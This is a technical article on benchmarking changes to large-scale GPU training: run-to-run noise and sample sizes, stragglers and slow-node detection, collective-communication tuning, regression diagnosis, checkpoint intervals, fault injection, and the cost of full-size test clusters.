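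A half-hour run has a couple of hundred training steps, but they aren't independent measurements, because they share the same nodes, network paths and temperature. The sample size is therefore the number of runs. Suppose single steps vary by 3%. If 200 steps were independent, their average would vary by only 0.2%, and a difference of 0.6% between two runs would look significant. If run averages actually vary by 1%, two runs of identical software will differ by more than 0.6% about two-thirds of the time.

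Pairing can eliminate most of the runs a test needs. If an engineer runs the old and new versions back to back on the same nodes, much of the noise affects both and cancels out in the difference between them. With a correlation of ρ between the two runs, the test needs 15.7 × (1 − ρ) × (σ/δ)² pairs. At 3% noise (σ) and a correlation of 0.9, detecting a 1% gain (δ) takes about 14 pairs, or 28 runs instead of 282 unpaired ones. The engineer should still spread the pairs over several sets of nodes.

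### Where the noise comes from

In *Holmes*, Yao, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured step times at Tencent for three months, in jobs on 352 to 8,192 GPUs. In one stretch of 600 steps on 4,096 GPUs, the average step took 8.40 seconds, but individual steps ranged from about 8.18 to 9.45 seconds. They list several possible causes, including network links that briefly drop out, other jobs on the same switches, and uneven load across the experts of a mixture-of-experts model.

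In a job on 3,072 GPUs, 39 of 1,000 steps took far longer than usual, including one that took 1.96 times the average. Problems in the network between machines caused 41.6% of these slowdowns, and problems in running work on the GPUs caused 34.6%.

One step that takes twice as long as usual raises the average step time of a 200-step run by 0.5%, half the gain in the example above. The median hardly changes, so it gives a steadier comparison. But if a new version caused more of these slow steps, the median would hide them, so an engineer should look at both the average and the median.

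Large jobs have more of these slow steps. On 8,192 GPUs, 17% of steps took at least 10% longer than average, nearly three times the share on 352 GPUs. The models also differed between jobs, so job size may not explain all of the increase.

Other noise comes from how a job divides its work. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (*Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, 2025) studied 3,079 ByteDance jobs that ran on at least 128 GPUs in the first five months of 2024. They recorded how long each operation took on each rank, then simulated each job without stragglers. For computation, they gave every rank the average time. If three ranks take 10 seconds and one takes 14, the average is 11, so they would count the job as about 27% slower than it would be without stragglers.

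By this measure, 42.5% of the jobs were at least 10% slower because of stragglers. According to Lablup, the study put the total loss at 10.4% of GPU-hours. The main causes were in the workload and the training program, and faulty machines contributed little. Some pipeline stages had more work than others, some micro-batches contained longer texts, and Python's garbage collection sometimes paused a rank to clear unused memory.

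Lablup also cites a study by Wu and colleagues of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs. The study examined fail-slow faults, in which a component keeps working but slows down. These faults affected 59% of the jobs that used 512 to 1,024 GPUs, and the average delay was 34.59%.

The two studies report different causes partly because they count different things. Lin and colleagues count a rank as a straggler if it finishes late for any reason, including having more work to do. A fail-slow study counts only components that get slower. A job with badly divided pipeline stages on healthy hardware would therefore count in the first study but not the second.

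Hardware and network problems were also less likely to appear on ByteDance's cluster. Its network had spare capacity and was carefully tuned to prevent congestion, and large jobs didn't share machines. If random hardware faults were the main cause of the slowdown, it should have increased with the number of GPUs, but it didn't. The slowdown was also similar in most steps of an affected job.

For a speed test, the causes of the slowdowns matter more than the percentages. Uneven work adds little noise if the old and new versions use the same data and divide the layers the same way, because it slows both equally. If the new version divides the layers differently, the change in waiting time is part of its real effect. But a hot GPU or a congested link may slow one run and not the next.

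### Removing slow nodes before the test

Liu and colleagues built Guard to find nodes that pass ordinary health checks but train slowly. During a job, it compares each node's temperature, clock speed, power use and network errors with those of the other nodes. If several of these measurements stay abnormal, Guard marks the node for a separate test and replaces it at the next checkpoint if the job is about 10% slower. If the slowdown reaches 20%, Guard immediately restarts the job with a healthy node.

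The separate test takes one to two hours. It measures the speed of each GPU and of the links inside the node, then runs the node with a second one. Liu and colleagues also tried groups of four and eight, but two nodes were enough to reveal most network faults. A quick check can easily miss these faults. When one GPU's network adapter failed, NCCL sent its traffic through another GPU's adapter without raising an alarm. The job continued, but each step took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4, a 3.6% difference that is larger than many of the gains engineers test for.

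Liu and colleagues report that Guard reduced "variance" from 20% to 1%. They are referring to variation in training step time between runs, not between nodes within a run. This variation determines how many runs a test needs. The paper doesn't define the percentages, but if they are standard deviations divided by the mean, detecting a 1% gain would have taken about 6,300 runs per version before Guard and 16 after.

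Other clusters probably have less to gain, because MFU on the Amazon cluster was only 5% with standard health checks alone. The full system raised it to 17%, while Meta reached 38 to 43% with Llama 405B. The Amazon comparison ran over months of real training, so other improvements may have contributed to the increase.

Guard missed 7.8% of slow nodes and wrongly flagged 12.4% of healthy ones. At these rates, in a cluster of 1,000 nodes with 10 slow ones, it would flag about 9 slow nodes and 123 healthy ones. Operators who permanently removed every flagged node would lose mostly healthy machines, so they need the second test.

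Removing slow nodes reduces noise, but it can also hide the value of a change. A communication library that routes data around slow links may have nothing to improve on a cluster without them. To test it, an engineer has to slow down a link on purpose, by the same amount for the old and new versions.

### Tuning collectives

Engineers can tune a collective in several ways without changing its result:

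| Setting | What it determines | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | whether data travel round a ring, along a tree or in another pattern | number of successive transfers against bandwidth |
| Protocol | how a rank signals that data are ready | short delay against bandwidth |
| Channels | how many parallel streams carry the data | communication speed against computing units left for the model |
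| Chunk size | how much data moves at a time | an early start for the next rank against overhead per chunk |
| Routing | which links and network adapters carry the data | short paths against evenly loaded ones |

Two algorithms, three protocols, six numbers of channels and five chunk sizes give 180 combinations, not counting the choice of route. The best combination depends on the amount of data. In a DeepSeek training job that Ferrero and colleagues simulated, individual collectives handled between 32 kilobytes and 2.4 gigabytes.

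A collective in a real job usually runs while the GPU is also computing, and both need the GPU's computing units. Running the collective on its own thousands of times and keeping the fastest combination takes seconds and needs no model, but it doesn't measure the effect of this competition.

Suppose a GPU has 132 computing units, as NVIDIA's H100 does, and each channel used by a collective occupies one unit. The GPU has to run a collective at the same time as a computation that would take 10 milliseconds with all 132 units. The collective takes 6 milliseconds with 16 channels and 4 milliseconds with 32.

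- With 16 channels, the computation has 116 units for the first 6 milliseconds and gets through 5.3 milliseconds' worth of work. The remaining 4.7 bring the total to 10.7 milliseconds.
- With 32 channels, the computation has 100 units for the first 4 milliseconds and gets through 3.0 milliseconds' worth. The remaining 7.0 bring the total to 11.0.

In a benchmark of the collective alone, 32 channels would look better because they cut its time by a third, but in the real job they make this part of the step about 2% longer.

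The time saved by a faster collective also depends on how many GPUs the test uses. Song and colleagues cite measurements of a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with tensor parallelism, in which collectives took 17% of the step on 8 GPUs and 43% on 32. If none of that time overlapped with computation, doubling the speed of the collectives would shorten the step by 8.5% on 8 GPUs and 21.5% on 32.

Even the time of a single collective is easy to misread. Suppose rank 0 enters an all-reduce at 0 milliseconds, rank 1 enters at 9, and both finish at 12. Rank 0's log shows 12 milliseconds, but rank 0 spent the first nine waiting for rank 1. Lin and colleagues therefore start timing when the last rank arrives, which gives 3 milliseconds. An engineer who averaged the two ranks' logged times would get 7.5 milliseconds and might try to fix the network when the problem is rank 1's late arrival.

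AutoCCL tunes NCCL's algorithm, protocol and channels during the early part of the training job itself, instead of using an artificial benchmark. Song and colleagues report that it made training 1.07 to 1.32 times as fast as with standard NCCL. By the formula above, confirming a 7% gain takes only about three runs per version even at 3% noise, far fewer than a 1% gain would need.

Ferrero and colleagues report a much larger speed-up, of up to 4.99 times, for MCCL, their library that adapts to degraded links, but that result comes from a simulation. Their test on real hardware used eight GPUs in two nodes. When they halved the bandwidth between a GPU in one node and a GPU in the other, the speed of an all-gather fell from 74 to 45 gigabytes per second. MCCL detected the fault, worked out new routes and switched to them within 78 milliseconds. The speed then rose to 60 gigabytes per second,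 recovering about half of the loss.

For the simulation, Ferrero and colleagues modelled one of 16 pipeline stages on 128 to 2,048 GPUs. They reduced the capacity of one GPU's network link to an eighth and assumed that information about the fault reached MCCL promptly. Under these conditions, training with MCCL was up to 4.99 times as fast as with NCCL for DeepSeek and 2.85 times as fast for Llama 405B. Without a fault, MCCL was no faster than NCCL.

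They used SimAI, which in the PrismLLM team's tests left out part of the work of mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek. If it did so here too, the simulation exaggerates the benefit of faster communication. The mechanism worked in the small hardware test, but the speed-up in a real large job is still unknown.

Meta has tested its NCCLX library on far larger clusters. Start-up on 96,000 GPUs was eleven times faster, a difference that is obvious from a single start. The improvement in step time was at most 12% for Llama 4 models, which is harder to measure at that size. One half-hour run on 96,000 GPUs uses 48,000 GPU-hours, so comparing two versions with 16 runs each would use about 1.5 million.

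With one run of each version, an engineer who already knows the noise from earlier runs has an 80% chance of detecting a gain about four times the noise. That is a gain of 4% when the noise is 1%, and 12% when the noise is 3%. A single comparison at this scale could therefore confirm a gain like Meta's largest, but would probably miss a gain of 2%.

### Tracing a slowdown to the software or a node

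When the new version is slower than the old one, the engineer still has to find out why. If it is slower on every set of nodes, the software is probably the cause. If it is slower on only one set, a likely cause is a node in that set, or an interaction between that node and the new software.

Sometimes both versions slow down because of software outside the training job. At Tencent, the throughput of a job on 4,096 GPUs fell by 16.7% within 15 minutes. After several hours, Yao and colleagues found that a new release of the company's network monitoring system was scanning NCCL's ports too often and taking CPU time from the job. An engineer who had deployed a training change at the same time might well have blamed that change. Rerunning the old version would have shown that it had slowed down too.

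Ant Group can't rely on such comparisons for every job, because its cluster of more than 6,000 GPUs trains many different models. *Flare* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the diagnostic system the company uses. Over three months and 3,047 jobs, the paper reports 57 fail-slow faults and 78 regressions, which it defines as lasting slowdowns caused by changes to the code or configuration. These rates are far lower than those in the two straggler studies, probably because they include only slowdowns that teams noticed and reported.

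A fail-slow fault usually shows up as a sudden drop in throughput during a job. A regression is harder to see because the job is slow from its first step. Comparing it with earlier jobs doesn't help much if they used a different model or different data. Flare therefore analyzes individual operations. If a kernel runs more slowly on one rank than on the others, Flare flags that GPU as a possible cause. If the kernel is slow for its size on all ranks, the cause is more likely the software.

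Flare also measures how long each communication kernel waits between its launch by the CPU and its start on the GPU. In a healthy job, the CPU works well ahead of the GPU and many kernels wait in a queue. If something holds up the CPU, the queue empties and kernels start almost immediately after launch, so unusually short waits are a warning sign. Flare compares the distribution of waiting times with that of earlier healthy jobs and checks which Python functions ran just before the delays.

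In one case, a developer training a 20-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs had accidentally left a timer on. To get exact times, the timer repeatedly made the CPU wait for the GPU. Turning it off raised MFU from 41.4% to 42.5%, a relative gain of 2.66%. The team had not noticed the slowdown when looking at the job's throughput, but the waiting times were clearly abnormal. At 3% noise, an engineer would have needed about 20 runs with the timer and 20 without to detect the slowdown from step times.

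In another case, a team moved an 80-billion-parameter model to Megatron with four-way tensor parallelism on 1,856 GPUs. The split reduced one dimension of a weight matrix from 33,936 to 8,484, a size that the GPU's matrix units handle badly. Together with a smaller batch, this cut the speed of the matrix multiplication by 65%. Flare flagged the slowdown, which the team hadn't reported. Engineers padded the dimension to 8,512, and MFU rose from 27% to 36%. They could have found this fault on a single GPU by testing the matrix in its new shape.

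Cui and colleagues checked Flare's diagnoses for 113 jobs from one week against the judgement of human experts. Flare correctly identified nine regressions and wrongly reported two others. The reported false-positive rate of 1.9% corresponds to 2 of the 104 other jobs, so the experts apparently found no regressions that Flare had missed, though they may have missed subtle ones themselves. Flare needs records of similar healthy jobs, so it can't assess a model with a very different architecture until it has collected new records.

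Flare can detect a slow collective, but finding where the delay began is harder because one slow rank delays all the others. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance system that records progress inside the collective. For each network connection, the system counts how many chunks of data the GPU has prepared, how many the network adapter has sent and how many the receiver has confirmed.

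If a GPU has prepared 100 chunks but the adapter has sent only 60, the cause is probably a problem in the adapter or a receiver that isn't ready. If the adapter has sent 100 but the receiver has confirmed only 60, the problem is in the network or at the receiving end. If all three counts are at 60 while other ranks have reached 100, the GPU isn't preparing data fast enough.

In one production job, an all-gather was occasionally slow. Mycroft's records showed that one of four channels took 75 milliseconds, while the other three took a normal 30. This made the network hardware an unlikely cause, and the chunk counts suggested that a GPU was late preparing its data.

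Deng and colleagues also deliberately caused seven types of fault on 32 GPUs, and Mycroft located each within 13 seconds. In production, Mycroft ran 1,253 analyses in two months and narrowed the problem to a single network connection in 705 of them. The team couldn't say how many of those diagnoses were right, because nobody knew the true cause of every fault.

Mycroft added 3 milliseconds to a 1,116-millisecond step. NVIDIA's general profiler, Nsight Systems, lengthened the same step to 1,900 milliseconds when it also recorded which code had launched each operation. Engineers should therefore turn off detailed profiling in runs that measure speed. By default, Mycroft starts an analysis only when throughput halves or the time between collectives doubles. It can find a badly slowed GPU during a test, but a change that makes every step 2% longer would not trigger an analysis.

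## Testing checkpointing and recovery from failures

A change to checkpointing or recovery helps only when something breaks, so an ordinary speed test can't measure its benefit. Engineers can either wait for failures or cause them. They also have to decide what to measure, because a failure wastes time in several ways and most changes address only one.

### Where the time goes after a failure

Recovery has five stages. The monitoring system flags the fault (detection), a person or an automated tool finds the faulty machine or code (diagnosis), and the scheduler supplies healthy machines (replacement). Every rank then loads the last checkpoint (reloading), and the job repeats the steps it had done since that checkpoint (recomputation).

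Wan and colleagues report these times from ByteDance:

| Stage | Time at ByteDance |
|---|---|
| Detection | 2 to 60 seconds with regular hardware checks, about 10 minutes if the job has to wait for a timeout |
| Diagnosis | 2 to 15 minutes with a clear error message, but over 1.5 hours for one hang and over 8 hours for one case of silent data corruption |
| Replacement | 13 minutes to requeue a job on 16,384 GPUs, about 1 minute to restart it on the same machines |
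| Reloading | no separate figure, but replacement, reloading and recomputation together often take over 10 minutes on 10,000 GPUs |
| Recomputation | up to 30 minutes with a checkpoint every half-hour, about one step with a checkpoint at every step |

The longest stage differs between clusters. On the 60 nodes that trained Solar Open, Lablup found that loading the checkpoint and the training data took a median of 31 minutes. Jobs that ended abnormally lost an average of 59 minutes of work done since the last checkpoint. Saving more often could therefore help at least as much as faster loading. A faster storage network would probably have helped little, because the job was reading at only about a fifth of the storage system's maximum speed.

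At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues timed the stages of restarting a training job on up to 98,000 GPUs. Getting machines took up to five minutes if the job released all the ones it had and requested new ones. The first training step after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the job was still compiling code and loading data. Some of these times varied a lot, but the team couldn't afford to repeat the experiments to average out the noise.

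### How often to save

To find the best interval between saves, let c be the time training loses to each save, t the time between saves and M the mean time between failures. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so it destroys t/2 of work on average. The share of time lost is

loss = c/t + t/(2M)

The loss is smallest at

t = √(2cM)

Under the Young-Daly rule, the best interval between checkpoints is roughly the square root of twice the save time multiplied by the mean time between failures. Suppose each save stops training for 30 seconds and failures come every 3.1 hours, or 11,160 seconds, as in the Llama 3 405B run. The best interval is then √(2 × 30 × 11,160) = 818 seconds, or 13.6 minutes. The job loses 3.7% of its time to saving and another 3.7% to repeating work after failures, about 7% in total.

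With eight times as many GPUs and the same failure rate per GPU, failures come every 23 minutes instead of every 3.1 hours. The best checkpoint interval falls to 4.8 minutes, and the share of time lost to saving checkpoints and redoing work rises to about 21%. If each restart takes ten minutes, restarts use a further 43% of the time, compared with 5% on the smaller cluster, however often the job saves.

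An engineer doesn't need to know the failure rate precisely to use the rule. An interval twice or half as long as the best one increases the loss by only a quarter, so 7.3% becomes 9.2%. Lablup estimated that, for most of the Solar Open run, a failure occurred every 56.2 hours and each save used 18 seconds of training time. The rule gives an interval of 45 minutes, but the job saved every 133.5 minutes, which raised the loss from 1.3% to 2.2%.

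It is easy to measure how much a save delays training, because a job can save many times in an hour. But the test has to run at full size, with every rank writing, or it will miss the congestion in shared storage. Engineers should also measure the step time around each save, not just the stall, since writing in the background can slow training. If a job saves at the optimal interval, the time it loses to saving and to redoing work after failures is roughly proportional to the square root of the delay per save, so cutting that delay to a hundredth cuts the lost time to about a tenth.

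### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection means causing faults deliberately to see how a system reacts. Engineers can imitate many kinds of fault in software, but each imitation leaves something out:

| Fault | How engineers can cause it | What the imitation leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | kill a process | damaged hardware, which would make a restart on the same machine fail again |
| Hang | stop one rank during a collective | misleading symptoms on other ranks |
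| Lost machine | remove it from the job | the time needed to find the machine |
| Slow link | limit its bandwidth | links that fail and recover repeatedly |
| Wrong arithmetic | change the result of a GPU instruction | effects of heat, timing and data |

Killing a process is the cheapest of these tests and works on a single node. *FailBench* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) reports results for 142 combinations of training set-up, recovery method and crash pattern on eight V100 GPUs. Keeping a copy of the model's state in another worker's memory slowed training by 3.7% in one set-up and by 176% in another. Restoring that copy took about 17 milliseconds, while reconnecting the workers took seconds, so a faster restore would hardly have shortened recovery.

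The paper's experiments injected only crashes, not slowdowns or silent corruption. The paper also warns that the overheads it measured don't carry over to the largest training jobs. Its findings about which set-ups stop completely when one worker dies should still apply to those jobs.

Hardware faults that produce wrong arithmetic are hard to simulate. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes altering the results of matrix-multiplication instructions while the program runs. Its experiments are stress tests, with higher fault rates than real clusters have, because they would otherwise take too long. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) argues that simple bit flips and short runs can miss problems that appear only later in training, such as delayed jumps in the loss.

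The timing of the fault also matters. A crash while the optimiser is updating the parameters can leave some of them updated and others not. If the update takes 2% of each step and an engineer kills processes at random moments, 35 kills have a 49% chance of all missing it. The engineer should therefore aim some kills at the update, and others at the gradient exchange and the checkpoint save.

Several hundred GPUs are enough to test whether a diagnostic tool finds the right machine. Salpekar and colleagues caused about 1,500 hangs in dozens of jobs of this size. Their tool identified the right machine in 97.8% of cases and included it in a short list of suspects in the rest. With so many trials, the margin of error is less than one percentage point. But every injected fault made the job hang, so the rate applies only to the kinds of hangs the team chose.

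Testers are unlikely to anticipate some faults. A firmware bug at Meta made storage drives read-only. On the Solar Open cluster, automatic restarts failed for hours because nobody had renewed the GPU licences after a hardware replacement. The affected nodes couldn't rejoin the pool, leaving fewer than the 60 the job needed. A test that replaced a node with a healthy one would have passed without revealing the licence problem.

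### What teams have tested, and on how many GPUs

Wan and colleagues tested ByteRobust's warm standbys on 1,024 machines with 16 GPUs each, or 16,384 GPUs. They kept four spare machines ready, which they estimated would cover simultaneous failures in 99% of cases. They then simulated the loss of one to four machines, and of 32 machines at once, as when a switch fails. In each case they measured the time from detecting the failure to resuming the job. Requeueing the whole job took 10.87 times as long on average, with each case weighted by its likelihood.

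This test needed only a few simulated failures per job size because the probabilities came from a model. However, the model assumes that machines fail independently and gives the 32-machine case a weight of 1%. In production, ByteRobust sometimes removes a whole pipeline group, for example eight machines, when it can't identify the faulty machine. This happened in about one in ten removals in two production jobs. Four spares can't replace eight machines, so the average gain in production is probably smaller than in the benchmark.

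On the same 16,384 GPUs, the team tested saving a checkpoint at every step. Each rank copies its state to its machine's main memory and sends a backup to another machine while the network is idle. With a 256-billion-parameter model, this method stopped training for 0.02 seconds per step and reduced MFU by 0.9%. Ordinary saving at every step stopped training for 13 seconds and reduced MFU by 57%.

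These figures imply steps of about 9.7 seconds without saving, so a 0.9% loss is about 0.09 seconds per step. The stall accounts for only about a quarter of that. The rest may come from backup traffic that slows training, or from noise, since the paper gives a single value for each setting. If each save adds 0.09 seconds and there is one failure every 3.1 hours, the Young-Daly rule gives an interval of four or five steps between saves, which would reduce the loss from 0.9% to 0.4%.

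The benchmark used NVIDIA L20 GPUs, while ByteDance's large production jobs ran on faster Hopper GPUs. Faster GPUs leave less time in each step to save backups while training continues, so the overhead could be higher in production. The benchmark also measured only saving, so engineers have to test separately that the job can resume from the backups when a machine dies.

Newer systems try to avoid reloading the model after a failure. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes one for failures that leave the hardware usable. A small separate process owns the GPU memory that holds the model, so the model survives when the training process crashes. A second training process, already connected to its counterparts on the other GPUs, then takes over.

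The researchers caused one failure every ten minutes on clusters of 6 and 72 A100 GPUs. Recovery was 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than with the best checkpointing systems, and productive training time rose by up to 13.7 percentage points.

The speed-up in recovery is more informative than the gain in productive time, which depends on how often the researchers cause failures. At the Llama 3 failure rate, a job on 72 GPUs would fail about once a month. A job would need about 300,000 GPUs to fail every ten minutes, and reconnecting the ranks could take much longer at that scale. Kim and colleagues also report over 95% productive time on 131,072 GPUs, but this result comes from a simulation.

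Leto's benefit also depends on what share of failures leave the hardware usable. At ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs. If all failures take equally long to recover from without Leto, and Leto recovers from these five times as fast, average recovery time falls by only 18%. In a study on 256 GPUs that Kim and colleagues cite, restarts could resolve 73% of failures, so the same assumptions would give a 58% reduction.

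Salpekar and colleagues tested their fault-tolerant training system at Meta, which restarts only the affected copy of the model, on 98,000 GPUs. They ran one short experiment with 12 copies of the model, each on 8,192 GPUs, spread over four buildings, and killed one copy.

The team expected to lose about a minute and a half when a copy failed, including 60 seconds to detect the failure and 20 to repeat the step, but the job lost about three minutes. A system that prevents sudden changes in power use reacted when all 98,000 GPUs stopped at once, adding 45 seconds. A bug that set up unnecessary connections added another 45. The power problem would have been hard to find on a small cluster.

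When the copy rejoined, the job lost another 100 seconds, for a measured total of about 4 minutes 40 seconds. The paper gives a total of about three minutes, which seems to assume that fixing the two problems saves the full 90 seconds. The estimate of 80% effective training time depends on this assumption. With the measured stalls, a failure every 18 minutes and ten minutes to repair a copy, effective training time would be about 72%. The team planned to repeat the test when enough GPUs became available.

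The same team found other problems by building an emulator that runs the training program on ordinary processors and replaces the GPU calculations with stand-ins. In an emulation of 100,000 GPUs, the program took nine seconds to determine which copies of the model were healthy. The engineers reduced this to 0.7 seconds and then measured the same time on the real cluster. Such an emulator can test scheduling, storage and coordination at full scale, but not GPU code.

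### Proving that failures have become rarer

Some changes are meant to prevent failures rather than shorten recovery. Engineers can't measure the overall benefit of these changes by injecting faults, because they decide how many faults to inject. They have to count real failures under the old and new versions.

If failures arrive independently at a constant rate, both versions run for the same number of GPU-hours and r is the new failure rate divided by the old one, the number of failures needed with the old version is about

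n = 7.84 × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)²

The factor 7.84 is the square of the 2.80 standard errors from the previous section, which give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a 20% fall, r is 0.8 and n is about 350. At the Llama 3 rate of one failure per 50,700 GPU-hours, each version has to run for about 18 million GPU-hours.

| Fall in the failure rate | Failures needed with the old version | GPU-hours per version | Days per version on 16,384 GPUs |
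|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,490 | 76 million | 192 |
| 20% | 350 | 18 million | 45 |
| 50% | 49 | 2.5 million | 6 |

Testing for a 20% fall would take 36 million GPU-hours for both versions together, more than the 30.84 million Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Real failures also come in bursts, for instance when one bad node keeps crashing jobs, so an actual test would need even more GPU-hours.

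A test takes fewer GPU-hours if it counts only the type of failure that the change should prevent. For example, network switches and cables caused 35 of the 419 interruptions in the Llama 3 run. A change that halved these would reduce total failures by only 4%, and proving that reduction would take about 450 million GPU-hours per version. Counting only network failures would lower this to about 30 million.

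Engineers can't always tell which failures came from the network. Kokolis and colleagues describe assigning causes to failures as a noisy process. An NCCL timeout can result from a network fault, or from another rank getting stuck loading data and never joining the collective.

Measuring recovery time takes far less GPU time, because an engineer can cause a failure as soon as the job is ready for one. A few injected faults are enough to reveal a tenfold improvement, but smaller improvements need more. Suppose recovery times vary by 30% from one failure to the next and a change shortens them by 20%. By the formula for speed tests, the engineer needs about 35 faults per version. If each takes 20 minutes, including the time to restart training, testing both versions uses about 380,000 GPU-hours on 16,384 GPUs, or 24,000 on 1,024.

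The engineer should test several types of fault and look at the slowest recoveries as well as the average. At ByteDance, restarting after a CUDA error, a general GPU software error, took 93 seconds on average but up to 10 minutes. The engineer can then combine the measured recovery times with failure rates from production logs to estimate ETTR, without waiting for hundreds of real failures.

Comparing recoveries from real failures is less reliable. Lablup reports a median downtime of 1.9 hours when automatic retries restored training and 3.3 hours when people did. But these medians come from only four automatic recoveries and 17 manual ones. Eight of the 12 series of automatic retries failed, and the four that succeeded probably dealt mostly with easier faults.

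### Whether failures limit the size of training runs

Many of these changes are meant for clusters much larger than today's. *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, argues that failures need not set a practical limit on the number of GPUs. It starts from a rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, at which a cluster of a million GPUs would have a failure every three minutes.

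Epoch AI compares the time between failures with the time needed to save a checkpoint. Llama 405B has about 4,860 gigabytes of state to save, which takes 2.4 seconds on storage that writes two terabytes per second. A cluster would need about 70 million GPUs before failures came every 2.4 seconds. If each GPU instead copies its state to the memory of four others, saving takes 0.32 seconds and the limit rises to about 560 million GPUs. Larger clusters would train larger models, which have more state to save, but their networks could also carry more data, so Epoch AI finds that failures set no practical limit on cluster size.

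The calculation leaves out the restart. For the Llama 3 405B run, Epoch AI estimates that checkpointing and recovery took 2.1% of the time, but the formula counts only saving and repeated work. Its own estimate of about five minutes to reload a checkpoint from storage would add 2.8%. The restart matters much more on larger clusters. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours:

| What has to fit between two failures | Time | GPUs at which failures come that often |
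|---|---|---|
| Copying to other GPUs' memory | 0.32 seconds | 560 million |
| Saving to storage | 2.5 seconds | about 70 million |
| Recovery on 64 GPUs with checkpoints in memory and prepared spares, measured by Kim and colleagues | 88 seconds | 2 million |
| Restart of a job on about 100,000 GPUs, measured by Salpekar and colleagues | 10 minutes | 300,000 |

A job at the sizes in the last column would make no progress. A job on a million GPUs would have to restart within 18 seconds to lose no more than 10% of its time to restarts. Epoch AI assumes that spare machines are ready and read the state directly from other GPUs, which would remove much of the ten minutes. But when Kim and colleagues used similar methods on 64 GPUs, loading and the remaining set-up still took 35 seconds, not counting any repeated work.

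The assumption that most needs testing is therefore that restart time stays short as the job grows. Injecting a few faults at each of several job sizes would test this. The evidence so far is mixed. At ByteDance, the time to restart on the same machines rose only from 46 seconds on 2,048 GPUs to 65 seconds on 16,384. At Meta, the time to connect all the ranks rose steeply between 16,000 and 98,000 GPUs.

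The requirement is less strict if the healthy copies of the model keep training, as in Meta's system. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose another way to keep training through failures, by having groups of machines repeat some of each other's work. They claim savings for up to 600,000 GPUs, but checked their formulas only in simulations.

Epoch AI also assumes that the GPUs holding copies of the same state fail independently. A fault that takes out a whole rack could destroy every copy if they are all nearby. Engineers can test for this by disconnecting a rack or switch and checking that the job still finds a copy elsewhere. Epoch AI accepts that a job still needs checkpoints in remote storage for disasters that affect a whole site.

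Engineers can't use fault injection to check whether the failure rate per GPU stays the same as clusters grow. Meta's rate per GPU was nearly three times as high at 100,000 GPUs as at 32,000. Once a cluster of that size exists, measuring the rate takes little time. At one failure every 18 minutes, a 100,000-GPU job has about 80 failures a day, enough to estimate the rate to within about 22% if failures are independent.

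## Running a full-scale test or trying the change in the live run

Some effects appear only when a job uses all its accelerators, so engineers eventually have to run the change at that size. They can set aside a cluster as large as the production job's for a test, or put the change into the production run and watch what happens. Engineers at Alibaba and ByteDance normally use the production run.

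### The price of a dedicated test

Meta used a cluster of 16,384 H100 GPUs for Llama 3 405B. A cluster that size provides 393,216 GPU-hours a day. The price of a GPU-hour depends heavily on how long the customer commits. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, based on a survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, puts the H100 at $2.35 an hour on a one-year contract in March 2026, up from $1.70 in October 2025.

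A test lasts only hours or days, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells short reservations for such jobs. Its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists $5.191 per H100-hour in US regions. TradingPedia's *AWS Raises GPU Capacity Block Prices 20% for AI Workloads* (2026) dates this price to 1 July. By October it had apparently risen another 15%, to $5.97, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated). Nebius, a smaller provider, charges $4.50 on demand from 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

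| Type of rental | Price per GPU-hour | One hour on 16,384 GPUs | One day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $38,500 | $924,000 |
| Nebius on demand, October 2026 (Asianet Newsable) | $4.50 | $73,700 | $1.77 million |
| AWS short reservation, July 2026 (AWS) | $5.19 | $85,000 | $2.04 million |
| AWS short reservation, October 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | $5.97 | $97,800 | $2.35 million |

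The contract price suits a company that already rents a large cluster, and the AWS price suits a team that needs one for a few days.

Suppose a team compares two versions by running them in the order old, new, new, old, for half an hour each and two hours in total. Wan and colleagues needed 768 seconds to queue and start a job of this size, and 65 seconds to change the code and restart on the same machines, so one full start and three restarts add 16 minutes. The test uses about 37,000 GPU-hours and costs $193,000 at the July AWS price. If run averages vary by 1%, the team can reliably detect a gain of about 3%.

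To detect a 1% gain, the team has to run each version 16 times. With quick restarts, that takes about 275,000 GPU-hours and costs $1.43 million. If the team has to queue the job again for every run, start-up adds $515,000 and brings the total to 374,000 GPU-hours, which is more than the 308,000 that a 1% gain would have saved on Llama 3.1 405B. The team might still recover the cost if it used the change to train later models.

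Failed runs add to the cost. At Llama 3's rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs has a 15% chance of an unexpected interruption in any half-hour, so a team that needs 32 complete half-hour runs should expect to repeat five or six. Launches can also fail because of a wrong setting or overloaded storage. Companies rarely publish how often this happens, but each hour lost to a failed launch on 16,384 GPUs costs $85,000 at the July AWS price. At that price, an eight-hour start-up like the one on the Solar Open cluster would cost $680,000.

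A company that tests on its own production cluster doesn't pay this rent a second time, but it loses training time. A one-day test uses 1.3% of the GPU-hours Meta needed for Llama 3.1 405B and delays the finished model by a day. An estimate of the test's cost should therefore include either the rent for an extra cluster or the training the test displaces, not both.

### Why money may not buy a large enough cluster

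AWS would not sell this test at its listed price. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, a customer can reserve at most 256 machines for any one date, across all its accounts. At eight GPUs per machine, that is 2,048 GPUs, an eighth of the cluster in the example. Customers can book up to eight weeks ahead and can't cancel, so a team whose code isn't ready on the day still pays.

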